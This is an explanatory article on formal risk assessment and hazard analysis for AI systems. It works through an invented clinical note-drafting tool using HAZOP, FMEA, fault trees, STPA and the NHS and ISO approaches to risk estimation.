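# Formal Risk Assessment and Engineering Design in AI System Safety

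## How does assessing risk differ from designing a system?

Risk assessment is the branch of safety engineering that deals with how a system could harm someone, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether the people responsible should accept the risk. Engineers developed the practice for machinery, chemical plants, aircraft and medical devices, and regulators and health services now expect it for software that contains AI. It is formal mostly because assessors use terms with fixed meanings, follow the same steps each time, and leave a written record that an outsider can check.

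Design, unlike risk assessment, starts with a need. The designer turns that need into a specification and builds something that satisfies it. The same person may do both design and risk assessment, and good designers worry about harm all the time, but a team can design a system very well and have hardly started assessing its risks. This happens easily with AI systems because the usual measures of a good model look so much like measures of safety.

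### From hazard to harm

Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety, particularly medical devices. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), written by a forum of medical device regulators, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, also includes damage to property and the environment. EU law on AI extends harm to fundamental rights, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard that Europe's standards bodies wrote to support the EU's AI Act, covers risks to these rights as well as to health and safety. In this sense, a recruitment tool that screens out applicants because of their ethnicity does harm even if it injures nobody.

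The remaining terms describe how harm comes about and what people do to prevent it. Suppose that hospital software shows a nurse the wrong medicine for a patient:

| Term | Meaning | In the medicine case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The wrong medicine on the screen |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people to a hazard | The nurse trusts the screen and prepares the medicine for the patient |
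| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health | The patient has a severe allergic reaction |
| Risk | The combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is | The chance of such a reaction, taken together with how badly it would injure the patient |
| Risk control | A measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm | A second check against the doctor's original prescription |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the controls are in place | The smaller chance that the second check misses the error too |

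Residual risk needs its own term because it is rarely zero. AAMI's *Medical devices* (2019), the American edition of ISO 14971, states that using a medical device involves some risk even after the manufacturer has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and that definition can fit several events in the same chain. The Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a consultancy's guide for device makers, takes a case much like this one and lists three candidates: the software bug, the wrong display and the wrong medication. The institute recommends using the word only for the last link before the hazardous situation, which would make the wrong medication the hazard and the display one of its causes. The regulators in IMDRF apply it to an earlier link, and speak of information hazards such as delayed, inappropriate or erroneous information.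 The earlier link is more convenient for a software maker, because the maker controls the display. Either convention works, but a team that mixes them will count the same danger twice or argue about whether it has been counted.

Software also cannot injure anyone directly, as a blade or a live wire can. It sends signals to a machine or gives information to a person, and any harm comes from what the machine or person then does. In the medicine case that person is the nurse, so nobody can work out the risk from the code alone. The risk also depends on whether the nurse is likely to notice the error, what else the nurse can check, and how ill the patient is.

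### Does it work, and whom could it hurt?

Designers ask whether a system meets its specification, while risk assessors ask what harm can result when people use it, including when it meets the specification.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car move into the correct lane for an approaching turn. A car could meet this every time and still swerve in front of another driver. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force any other road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. This requirement comes from considering other drivers, whom the first requirement does not mention, rather than from the task of making the turn.

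Khlaaf uses the distinction to criticise the common habit in AI research of treating safety as a matter of alignment, meaning that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. In Khlaaf's view, an alignment goal is one more system requirement, a statement of what somebody wants the system to do, and meeting it does not show that the system is harmless. Alignment researchers could fairly reply that the values they have in mind include not hurting people. But even a well-intentioned specification can have harmful consequences that its writers did not foresee, so someone has to look for them.

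In a way, this does show the need for better specifications. Once an assessor has worked out the rule about lane boundaries, it goes into the specification, and the designer builds and tests it like any other. Assessment contributes the search that produced the rule. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, argues in a Communications of the ACM column that the effort should go into this search. In hundreds of software-related accidents, she found none caused by faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Virtually all of them stemmed from unsafe requirements.

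That judgement comes from one very experienced investigator and isn't based on a count with published criteria. It also depends heavily on what "complete" means, because after almost any accident one can name a requirement that somebody ought to have written. And it fits AI less well than conventional control software. When a language model adds a drug that nobody mentioned to a medical note, the requirement may have been sound and the model simply failed to meet it. An assessor of AI therefore has to consider both flawed requirements and failures to meet sound ones. IMDRF advises this too, recommending that assessors look for hazardous situations that arise from deliberate design decisions as well as from unintended failures.

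AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, show that a product can work as intended while its safety remains unknown. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) reviews a set of studies and concludes that the products do what their makers promise, since clinicians report spending less time on documentation and the notes are often of reasonable quality. But it calls their safety an urgent and unanswered question. Some of the risks it raises could arise even when the software works correctly. Writing a note is part of how a clinician thinks a case through, and nobody yet knows how that thinking changes when software writes the draft. In one survey, a meaningful proportion of patients indicated that they might hold back sensitive information if a listening device was in the room, and even a flawless record of the conversation would lack that information. The paper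 also insists that scribes be compared fairly with clinicians writing their own notes, since tired and overloaded clinicians make mistakes that a scribe may sometimes prevent.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system will run without failure for a given time under given conditions. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticizes much of the policy debate about AI for confusing reliability with safety. Leveson illustrates the difference with a gun that is reliable and safe when fired into an empty desert, but just as reliable and no longer safe when fired in a crowded shopping mall. A chemical plant can also run without interruption for years while poisoning the land around it. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

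A system can also be unreliable but safe. A railway signal that turns red at every minor electrical fault is unreliable, but it stops the trains, and a stationary train is fairly safe. An aircraft engine that shut down at every minor fault would be dangerous. Even with office software, whether a breakdown is harmless depends on who needs the output. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for health organisations that adopt AI scribes, lists missing information and delayed outputs among the possible clinical hazards.

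Reliability still matters. In a smoke alarm, whose whole job is to protect people, reliability and safety are nearly the same thing. But most systems have some other job, and evidence that they do it reliably does not show whether they harm bystanders.

### Why accuracy is not a measure of risk

AI developers most often quote accuracy, the proportion of correct outputs on a fixed set of test cases. Accuracy alone does not establish how reliable a model will be in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the test cases may not resemble users' actual inputs, and that the same software can be much more reliable for one group of users than for another. Accuracy is an even weaker measure of risk, because it counts errors without measuring how each one affects people.

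*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that an AI scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, about 2 per cent, in simulated medication histories. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth. In another, the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. Each of these errors lowers the accuracy score by the same amount.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, measured how uneven errors can be. They gave recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared the notes with human-checked transcripts. Four doctors then scored every error for clinical severity from 1 to 5. In the table, an error is severe if its average score was 4 or higher, and the last column is the product of the other two.

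| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of this type that was severe | Severe errors per 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission (something said is missing from the note) | 83.8% | 5.3% | about 44 |
| Factual inaccuracy (the note contradicts what was said) | 8.3% | 17.6% | about 15 |
| Hallucination (the note contains something nobody said) | 7.8% | 18.8% | about 15 |

Suppose a developer changes the model so that it makes ten fewer omissions and five more hallucinations. The model makes five fewer errors overall, so its accuracy improves, but it also becomes more dangerous. At these rates, ten omissions include about 0.5 severe errors, while five hallucinations include about 0.9. It would be just as wrong to focus only on hallucinations, because omissions are so common that they made up 60 per cent of the severe errors.

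The exact rates deserve little weight today. Draper and colleagues tested products from between August 2024 and January 2025, on only eight consultations, and the severity scores are doctors' opinions of what an error could do, not records of injured patients. They also note that a full risk assessment would have to include the probability of occurrence. The argument depends only on some kinds of error being worse than others, which is hardly in doubt in medicine.

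### The assessment cycle

Assessors begin by establishing what the system is for, who will operate it, on whom and where, and what misuse can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour. They then look for hazards, for instance by asking "what if" about each function in turn, as NHS England describes the work to general practices. They estimate the risk from each hazard and compare it with criteria the organisation set beforehand. Where a risk is too high, they choose controls, verify that they work, and check whether they have created new hazards. They then judge the remaining risk, first for each hazard and then for the system as a whole. Once the system is in use, they monitor it and return to an earlier step if there is an incident, an update or a new group of users.

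Design and risk assessment overlap in the controls, because most controls are changes to the design, such as the rule about lane boundaries or a second check built into the medicine software. Leveson recommends eliminating a hazard where possible and otherwise preventing or mitigating it at the level of the whole system. This is far easier before the design is settled, so IMDRF wants makers to characterise the risks early in the design phase. Late in a project, the hazard may be too expensive to remove, leaving the team with a warning label or a training session.

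However, the maker cannot complete the risk assessment alone. IMDRF treats otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different settings, because the risk changes with the setting. In England, the maker of health software assesses the product, and a practice that adopts it must then do its own assessment.

### An example: the note-drafting tool

The example in this section is a tool that records a medical consultation and drafts the note. The tool and all its figures are invented, but it resembles products that the NHS already uses. A doctor or nurse in an English general practice starts the recording at the beginning of an appointment. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, and a language model condenses it into a structured note with the patient's history, the findings, the clinician's assessment and the plan. The draft enters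 the patient's record only after the clinician has read, corrected and signed it.

The intended purpose is the use, users and conditions that the provider specifies for the system. Using IMDRF's template, the provider of this tool might write: "The software is for doctors and nurses in general practice, for face-to-face consultations in English with adult patients. It uses audio of the consultation to produce a draft note, which the clinician who held the consultation must review and sign. It is not for suggesting diagnoses, treatments or doses."

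The last sentence of the statement can affect whether the tool is regulated as a medical device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the UK's medicines and devices regulator, confirms that some products intended solely to transcribe and summarise conversations for a clinician's review are not regulated as medical devices, while products intended to support diagnosis or treatment are. The provider of the note-drafting tool may therefore be exempt from the device rules, but it must still meet the requirement for a safety assessment, which NHS England applies to digital products in the NHS whether or not they count as medical devices.

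## How are the hazards of an AI system found?

The provider of the note-drafting tool could start by trying it out and counting the mistakes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a careful trial of this kind. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 for hallucinations, bias, accidental inclusions and accidental omissions. They also rated how badly each error could harm a patient if nobody corrected it. Such a trial is worth running, but it only catches errors that turn up in the sample while physicians are looking for them, so it reveals little about what happens when physicians are too busy to read the drafts properly.

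Hazard analysis starts from a description of the system and the people around it. Analysts use this to reason about what could go wrong, so they can begin before there is anything to test. They usually have some material to start with, such as the checklists of known hazards and the history of similar systems mentioned in ASEMS, the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance. They then follow a structured method.

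The main methods differ in where analysts begin. A what-if workshop begins with a question, HAZOP with a departure from the design, FMEA with a part that fails, a fault tree with the accident, and STPA with a command from a person or a system. Some of these methods are more than 60 years old, but engineers still use them for new software. A guide for the German car industry, VDA (2025), covers what-if workshops, HAZOP and STPA, and includes a HAZOP of a door-opener app.

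### What-if workshops

The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) is quick and fairly informal, and NHS England lists it among the methods for health software. ASEMS's *SWIFT* recommends a team of four to eight people, including a leader and someone to take notes. For the note-drafting tool, the team might consist of two GPs, a practice nurse, an engineer from the provider, and the Clinical Safety Officer. In England, this officer is a registered clinician, trained in risk management, who oversees the safety assessment of health software.

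Before the workshop, the leader compiles a checklist from accident reports, standards and legislation. The team then takes one category of problem at a time, such as operating errors or equipment malfunctions, and members call out questions. They write down as many as they can before answering any, because people can forget their questions during a discussion. The leader turns to the checklist only when the ideas run out, so that the team doesn't rely on it too early. The team then goes back through the questions, works out the consequences of each, and decides whether the existing safeguards are enough. A four-column log records the questions, consequences, safeguards and any recommendations.

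At the workshop on the note-drafting tool, the nurse might ask, "What if the patient brings up something important at the door, after the clinician has stopped recording?" An engineer might never think of this question, which comes easily to people who work in a surgery. But the method depends entirely on what the people in the room know. If nobody thinks of a question, nothing in the procedure will prompt it, and a reviewer will struggle to spot the gap because there is no fixed list to compare the log with.

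### HAZOP

ICI, a British chemical company, developed the hazard and operability study in the early 1960s because the quality of its reviews depended too much on who took part. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, the chemical industry adopted the method widely after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people.

A HAZOP team needs a detailed description of the design. The team divides the system into sections and writes down each section's design intent, or what it is supposed to do. It then applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each intent to produce a list of deviations. For each credible deviation, the team records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any recommendation.

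ASEMS applies both HAZOP and a what-if workshop to the same job, a tanker refuelling another ship at sea. The HAZOP sheet includes fuel siphoning back when the crew disconnects the hose, a hazard found with the guide word "reverse" and missing from the what-if sheet. Two other hazards are only on the what-if sheet, an operator connecting the hose to the wrong tank and a ship having to manoeuvre in an emergency. Only the burst hose appears on both. These are short teaching examples, and full studies would overlap more, but the difference makes sense because guide words keep the team's attention on the flow of fuel, while what-if questions can be about anything on the ship.

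In software, the team traces the flow of information instead of fuel. One stage of the note-drafting tool, for example, turns a spoken treatment decision into the plan section of the note. The design intent of this stage might be that "the plan lists every medicine the clinician has decided on, with the name, dose and frequency as spoken, and no others." Suppose the clinician has decided on prednisolone, a steroid, at 15 mg a day.

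| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The plan omits prednisolone | The patient and clinician spoke at the same time |
| More | The plan gives the dose as 50 mg | The speech recogniser took "fifteen" for "fifty" |
| Less | The plan gives the dose as 5 mg | Noise covered part of the word |
| Other than | The plan lists propranolol, a heart drug | The two names sound alike |
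| As well as | The plan also lists ibuprofen, which the patient gave up last year | The language model mixed the patient's history into the plan |
| Late | The draft appears after the next patient has come in | The provider's server was slow |

Real AI scribes have made similar mistakes. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that, in simulated medication histories, a scribe recorded a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg ("more") and replaced one of the two drugs in a combined product with a different drug ("other than"). *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of a scribe in a heart clinic, describes a draft note that advised the patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer ("as well as").

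The clinician prescribes in a separate program, so the patient may well go home with the right tablets even if the note is wrong. The danger comes later, when a colleague or a hospital doctor reads "50 mg" in the signed note and prescribes that dose. Even the late draft can lead to a wrong prescription, because a clinician who is already listening to the next patient may sign it after a glance.

HAZOP takes a lot of experts' time, and ASEMS cautions that it concentrates on single failures rather than combinations. A weakness that matters more for software is that HAZOP looks only for deviations from the design intent, so if the intent itself is unsafe, no guide word will pick up the hazard when the system follows it. For example, if the clinician says "fifty" by mistake, a tool that writes 50 mg has done exactly what its designers intended.

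### FMEA

Failure modes and effects analysis goes back to a 1949 US military procedure, and NASA used it in the Apollo programme. The analyst needs a breakdown of the system into parts, and asks how each part can fail, what would cause the failure, what the effects would be and how serious, how anyone would detect it, and what safeguards exist. One person can do this alone, whereas HAZOP usually needs a team.

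The note-drafting tool has a microphone, a speech recogniser, a language model, a screen and a link to the patient's record. A row for the language model might look like this, with the columns turned into lines:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Language model: condenses the transcript into a structured note |
| Failure mode | Writes a dose that differs from the one in the transcript |
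| Possible cause | A different dose often accompanied this drug in the training data |
| Immediate effect | The draft contains the wrong dose |
| Effect on the whole system | The signed note contains the wrong dose, and a later prescriber may rely on it |
| Seriousness | Potentially severe, depending on the drug and the patient |
| Detection | The clinician reads the draft |
| Existing safeguard | The clinician must sign the draft before it enters the record |

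The last two lines describe a single action by the clinician, so they provide one layer of protection, not two. If the clinician signs without reading, that layer fails. Filling in the form makes this fairly easy to notice, provided the analyst doesn't count each box as a separate layer.

ASEMS's *FMEA/FMECA* describes the method as best suited to mechanical and electrical equipment. Analysts generally take failures one at a time, so they can overlook dangerous combinations. Most accidents also involve people or outside events to a significant degree, and analysts don't usually count these as failure modes. Analysts also have to document every failure, so the table fills up with ones that have no serious consequences.

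### Fault trees

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event, called the top event, down through its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. The analyst must therefore already know the hazard, and uses the tree to find out how it could happen.

Let the top event T be "the signed note contains a wrong drug or dose", and consider four possible causes:

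- A: the speech recogniser mishears the drug or dose.
- B: the language model changes it.
- C: the clinician signs without noticing the error in the draft.
- D: the clinician introduces an error while editing, and signs it.

The tree then amounts to a short formula:

T = ((A OR B) AND C) OR D

The smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event are its minimal cut sets. In this tree they are A with C, B with C, and D alone. ASEMS's *Fault Tree Analysis* gives a rule of thumb for major hazards, under which cut sets of one or two events call for additional safeguards, while those of five or more are probably adequate. All three cut sets in this tree have only one or two events. The rule comes from a different field and nobody should apply it mechanically to a clinical note, but it does draw attention to how few events it takes for a misheard word to reach the record.

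Each tree covers only one top event and contains only the causes the analyst has thought of. Analysts working by hand also assume the events are independent, which can be badly wrong. In a noisy, overbooked surgery, the recogniser is more likely to mishear a dose and the clinician is more likely to miss the error, so A and C would occur together more often than if they were independent.

### STPA

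System-theoretic process analysis, the newest of these methods, was developed by Nancy Leveson for accidents in which every part does what it should. One example in the practitioners' handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded, their sensors gave false signals, as engineers could have expected. The software interpreted these signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. It met its requirements, which didn't mention the false signals. An FMEA analyst would have had trouble identifying a part that had failed.

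The analysis has four steps. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the whole system could lead to them. For the note-drafting tool, the loss is injury to a patient, and the hazard is a signed note with the wrong drug or dose. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a faulty component at this stage because doing so narrows the search too early.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. They need only a rough idea of the design for this, so they can do it before anyone has chosen the components. For the tool, the main links are these:

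| From | To | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Tool | Start and stop the recording; correct the draft | The draft note |
| Clinician | Record | Sign the note | Earlier notes and the list of current medicines |
| Clinician | Patient | Give advice and treatment | The patient's account of symptoms and medicines |

The tool also picks up the patient's voice directly, and it sends the note to the record when the clinician signs. Drawing the diagram can already expose problems. In this version, no information travels from the record to the tool, so the tool cannot detect that the draft names a drug the patient has never taken. The draft also doesn't show the clinician which words the recogniser transcribed with low confidence.

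The third step is to take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, and Leveson and Thomas hold that they are provably complete:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The clinician changes a dose but leaves the note unsigned, so a colleague next day finds the old dose in the last signed note |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The clinician signs a draft that has 50 mg where the decision was 15 mg |
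| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The clinician signs before the tool has added the end of the consultation, where the dose changed |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The clinician ends the recording before a last question from the patient leads to a different dose |

The last example concerns recording because only a continuing action can stop too soon, and signing happens in an instant. Each entry also states the circumstances, since signing is safe most of the time. Analysts have to think of these circumstances themselves, so the analysis may be incomplete even if the list of four possibilities is complete.

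Finally, the analysts ask why someone would do each of these things. A clinician might sign the wrong dose after a string of accurate drafts, because 50 mg is a believable dose and nothing on the screen marks it as doubtful. The analysts must also consider cases where the command was right but the system did not carry it out properly. For example, the clinician corrects the dose and signs, but the link to the record sends the earlier version. This failure would not appear in a study of draft quality alone.

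The analysts produce a list of these scenarios and a set of constraints, which they write by restating each unsafe command as a rule against it. For example, the clinician must not sign a note whose doses differ from those decided in the consultation. Enforcing this constraint is a separate problem, and a sentence in the training manual would do little to solve it.

STPA also has gaps. Its control diagrams do not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. Analysts consider the worst case rather than likelihood, so they produce a long list that is not ranked by probability. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA found everything the older methods did, and more, in every evaluation comparing them. They teach the method, so experiments with independent teams would be better evidence. STPA has spread well beyond aviation, and *Systematic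 Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that companies building the most advanced models try it on one threat first.

HAZOP, FMEA and STPA all revealed the same hazard, a wrong drug or dose in the signed note. The team should enter it as one hazard in the hazard log, which tracks hazards and what the team does about them, and list the misheard word, the altered dose, the hurried signature and the faulty link as its causes.

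### What learned components add

A learned component, such as the speech recogniser or the language model, gets its behaviour from training on data. This makes it harder to use any method that compares what a system does with what it should do. The team that studied the refuelling job knew that the pump should deliver 500 litres a minute, but nobody has written down the correct note for every possible consultation, and two good doctors would write different notes for the same one. The team studying the note-writing system has to describe what any acceptable note must contain, as in the design intent above, and accept that some questions stay open, such as whether the plan should include a drug that the clinician and patient agreed to think about next month.

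A model's mistakes are also hard to foresee by imagining what a person would get wrong. In the heart clinic, the scribe, working in Dutch, turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient reported no fun. Any clinician will notice "plant care", but substitutions that look like ordinary medicine are more worrying and are the hardest to think of in a workshop.

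Some causes of hazards lie in the training data and would not appear in any diagram of the finished product. If the recogniser was trained mostly on speakers with certain accents, it may mishear doses more often from speakers with other accents. A HAZOP team can account for this by asking which patients and clinicians each deviation would affect most.

Conditions can also change after the hazard analysis is done. New drugs come onto the market with names that were not in the training data, a practice registers patients who speak differently from its existing ones, and the provider replaces the language model with a newer version. Physical equipment changes too, but a pump wears gradually and engineers know roughly what to expect. A model update can suddenly make part of the hazard analysis wrong, even if no one at the practice has changed the tool.

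People's behavior also changes as they use a system. *AI Scribes in Health Care* lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, among the potential risks of scribes. For the note-drafting tool, this bias threatens the clinician's review of each draft, the safeguard on which almost everything depends. A clinician who finds a mistake in every third draft will keep reading closely, but one who has just signed two hundred good drafts probably won't. A more accurate model could therefore reduce the number of errors in drafts but increase the share of those errors that reach the record. Reasoning in a workshop can't settle whether the second effect ever outweighs the first, so it needs to be measured in the practices that use the tool.

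### An early application to text-to-image models

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. The study is still useful, though those models are long out of date, because the researchers looked mostly at what surrounded the model. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who built, evaluated or released such models. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and using the product to make a film storyboard. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

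| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe commands from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |

The most interesting finding concerned a routine step in the data preparation, a filter that removes text in languages other than English. With each method, the researchers realised that the filter might also remove English words that are new or that only certain social groups use. A model trained on the remaining text would be worse at drawing whatever those words describe, and artists from those groups would find it less useful. A test of the finished model could easily miss this, since testers who write prompts in standard English would get good pictures.

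STPA also found problems between teams, because the control diagram included people. The team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver its filtering rules too late for the product team to use them. In another case, the product team adjusted the model without seeing the results from the filter that checked the model's pictures. Testing the model could not reveal either problem, because neither is in the model.

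These were predictions, and Rismani and colleagues did not show that any had happened. They describe the work as a proof of concept by researchers who had some training in the methods but not ten years' experience in safety engineering. They judged novelty by what they knew of the published literature, so people inside the companies may already have known about some of the problems. They did not analyze the model itself because they found its architecture hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure. A hazard that arises inside the model would appear in such an analysis only through its effects.

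### A robot for breast screening

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley et al., 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray. It is meant for people who lack the upper-body strength to hold the position themselves, including many wheelchair users. Staff cannot hold these patients in place because of the radiation.

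With help from radiographers, roboticists and a spinal injuries charity, the researchers mapped the procedure in eight steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They wrote 19 requirements for the robot and then looked for hazards in two ways. One was SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, with the guide words "omission", "commission" (the system does something nobody asked for), "early", "late" and "value". The other was STPA, which they applied only to unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient.

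Many of the hazards could arise from people's actions without any part breaking. A radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient had settled, or take the X-ray before checking that everything was still. A patient might move away before the arms had returned to rest. The researchers also identified errors that could occur at any step, including misreading the robot's status and trusting the automation too much. They found that people had the most opportunities to make errors while the system was working out the patient's posture and while the arms were moving.

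As a result, they tightened all 19 requirements and added eight. The first requirement had been that the robot respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second. A robot that always met it would pass an ordinary test of response time, but if the radiographer gave a command too early, it would promptly move a patient who wasn't ready. The revised requirement makes the robot wait until it has finished starting up, the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and then respond in less than a second. One of the new requirements sets a minimum settling time after any change of posture.

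The researchers attribute 13 of the 27 revised or new requirements to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. They argue that either method by itself would probably have missed some hazards. The figures are consistent with that view but can't establish it, because the researchers chose to use SHARD for technical faults and STPA for human actions, which made limited overlap inevitable. Testing whether one method would have been enough would require two separate teams to analyse the whole robot, one using SHARD and the other STPA.

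The study also came before any clinical use. The researchers worked from a model of the procedure and experts' judgement, and they recommend verifying and testing the new requirements rather than treating them as proof that the robot is safe. For example, a settling time protects the patient only if the sensors can detect when she has stopped moving.

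## How is the size of a risk estimated?

The note-drafting tool's hazard log now has an entry for a wrong drug or dose, and a real log would have dozens more. To decide which hazards need the most attention, the team estimates how severe the harm from each could be and how likely that harm is.

The team should estimate severity and probability separately. Under the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, the medical device standard, severity categories should not include any element of probability. A GP who rates a fatal overdose as "moderate" because it rarely happens will count its rarity twice, once under severity and again under probability.

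### The severity and likelihood matrix

Teams often combine the two estimates in a grid called a risk matrix. The one below comes from the safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, a specification for shared care records. The team chooses a row and a column and reads off a score from 1 to 5.

| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
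|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team needs to take no further action on a risk that scores 1, but must eliminate or reduce a risk that scores 4 or 5. The severity categories account for the number of patients as well as the injury. A severe injury to one patient who should soon recover is "considerable", one death is "major", and several deaths are "catastrophic".

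The likelihood levels are vaguer. The NHS defines "medium" only as "possible", which could describe almost anything in the log. The 2007 edition of ISO 14971 recommends giving each level a range of numbers when there are enough data. Its example runs from "improbable", less than one in a million, to "frequent", one in a thousand or more, and each level in between covers a tenfold range. If the data are poor, a good description in words is better than an inaccurate number. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the current edition, moved several of the guidance annexes to a separate report.

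Numerical estimates of severity are less common, because it is hard to compare a death with a permanent disability. Harm to fundamental rights is even harder to measure. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a breach of privacy may leave no visible damage, and that the seriousness of a harm can depend on whose perspective one takes. They suggest ranking such harms by how far they interfere with a right, which doesn't require giving them a monetary value.

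### P1 and P2

Makers of medical devices often split the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation then leads to harm. The overall probability, as *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) explains, is the product:

P = P1 × P2

P2 is conditional on the hazardous situation having occurred, so the two parts don't have to be independent, whereas the causes in a simple fault tree do.

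Suppose the practices using the note-drafting tool produce 1,000 notes a day in total, 1 draft in 500 has a wrong drug or dose, and 1 in 20 uncorrected errors leads to harm. The team first estimates the risk without any controls, so it assumes that nobody corrects the faulty drafts and that every one of them exposes a patient to the hazard.

- P1 = 1/500 = 0.002
- P2 = 1/20 = 0.05
- P = 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 notes
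- Expected harms = 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 a day, or about one every ten days

The team can estimate P1 by comparing drafts with recordings. P2 is much less certain. It depends on how often someone prescribes from the note, whether a pharmacist would question the dose, and what the dose would do to that patient, so the team will probably have to rely on clinicians' judgement. If P2 were 1 in 5, the team should expect 20 harms every 50 days, but if it were 1 in 100, they should expect only one. Because a wrong dose can cause anything from a rash to death, the team should estimate a separate P2 for each level of severity.

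The split seems useful for software that gives information to people. It separates what the provider can measure from what only those who know the clinic can judge, whereas a single figure of 1 in 10,000 would not show how much of it was a guess. Some practitioners reject the split. In Bills and O'Leary's *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an exchange on a forum for regulatory specialists, O'Leary calls it a teaching device that nobody should use in practice, and notes that the annex describing it creates no requirements.

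### Per note or per year?

If the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 per note, the team should expect about 25 harms from the 250,000 notes the practices produce in a year of 250 working days. Suppose each is a severe injury to one patient who soon recovers, which the NHS matrix classes as "considerable". If the team rates the likelihood per note, it will choose "very low" and get a score of 2, which is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it was worth. If it rates the likelihood that such an injury will happen during the year, it will choose "very high" and get a score of 4, which is unacceptable.

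Both teams have done the arithmetic correctly, and the definitions in the matrix don't settle which answer is right. Gasiola and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the EU's AI Act, which doesn't specify which event's probability to estimate. They worry that companies will pick whichever reading makes their system look less risky, and recommend estimating the risk under several readings. At a minimum, the team should write the unit next to every probability in the log and use the same unit throughout.

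### Integrity levels in cars

Car makers add a third factor. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate the severity of a hazardous event, the exposure to it and its controllability. Exposure means how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, such as driving at speed, and does not mean how often the fault occurs. Controllability is how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, lists the ratings:

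| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Together the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding them up. A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums have no integrity level.

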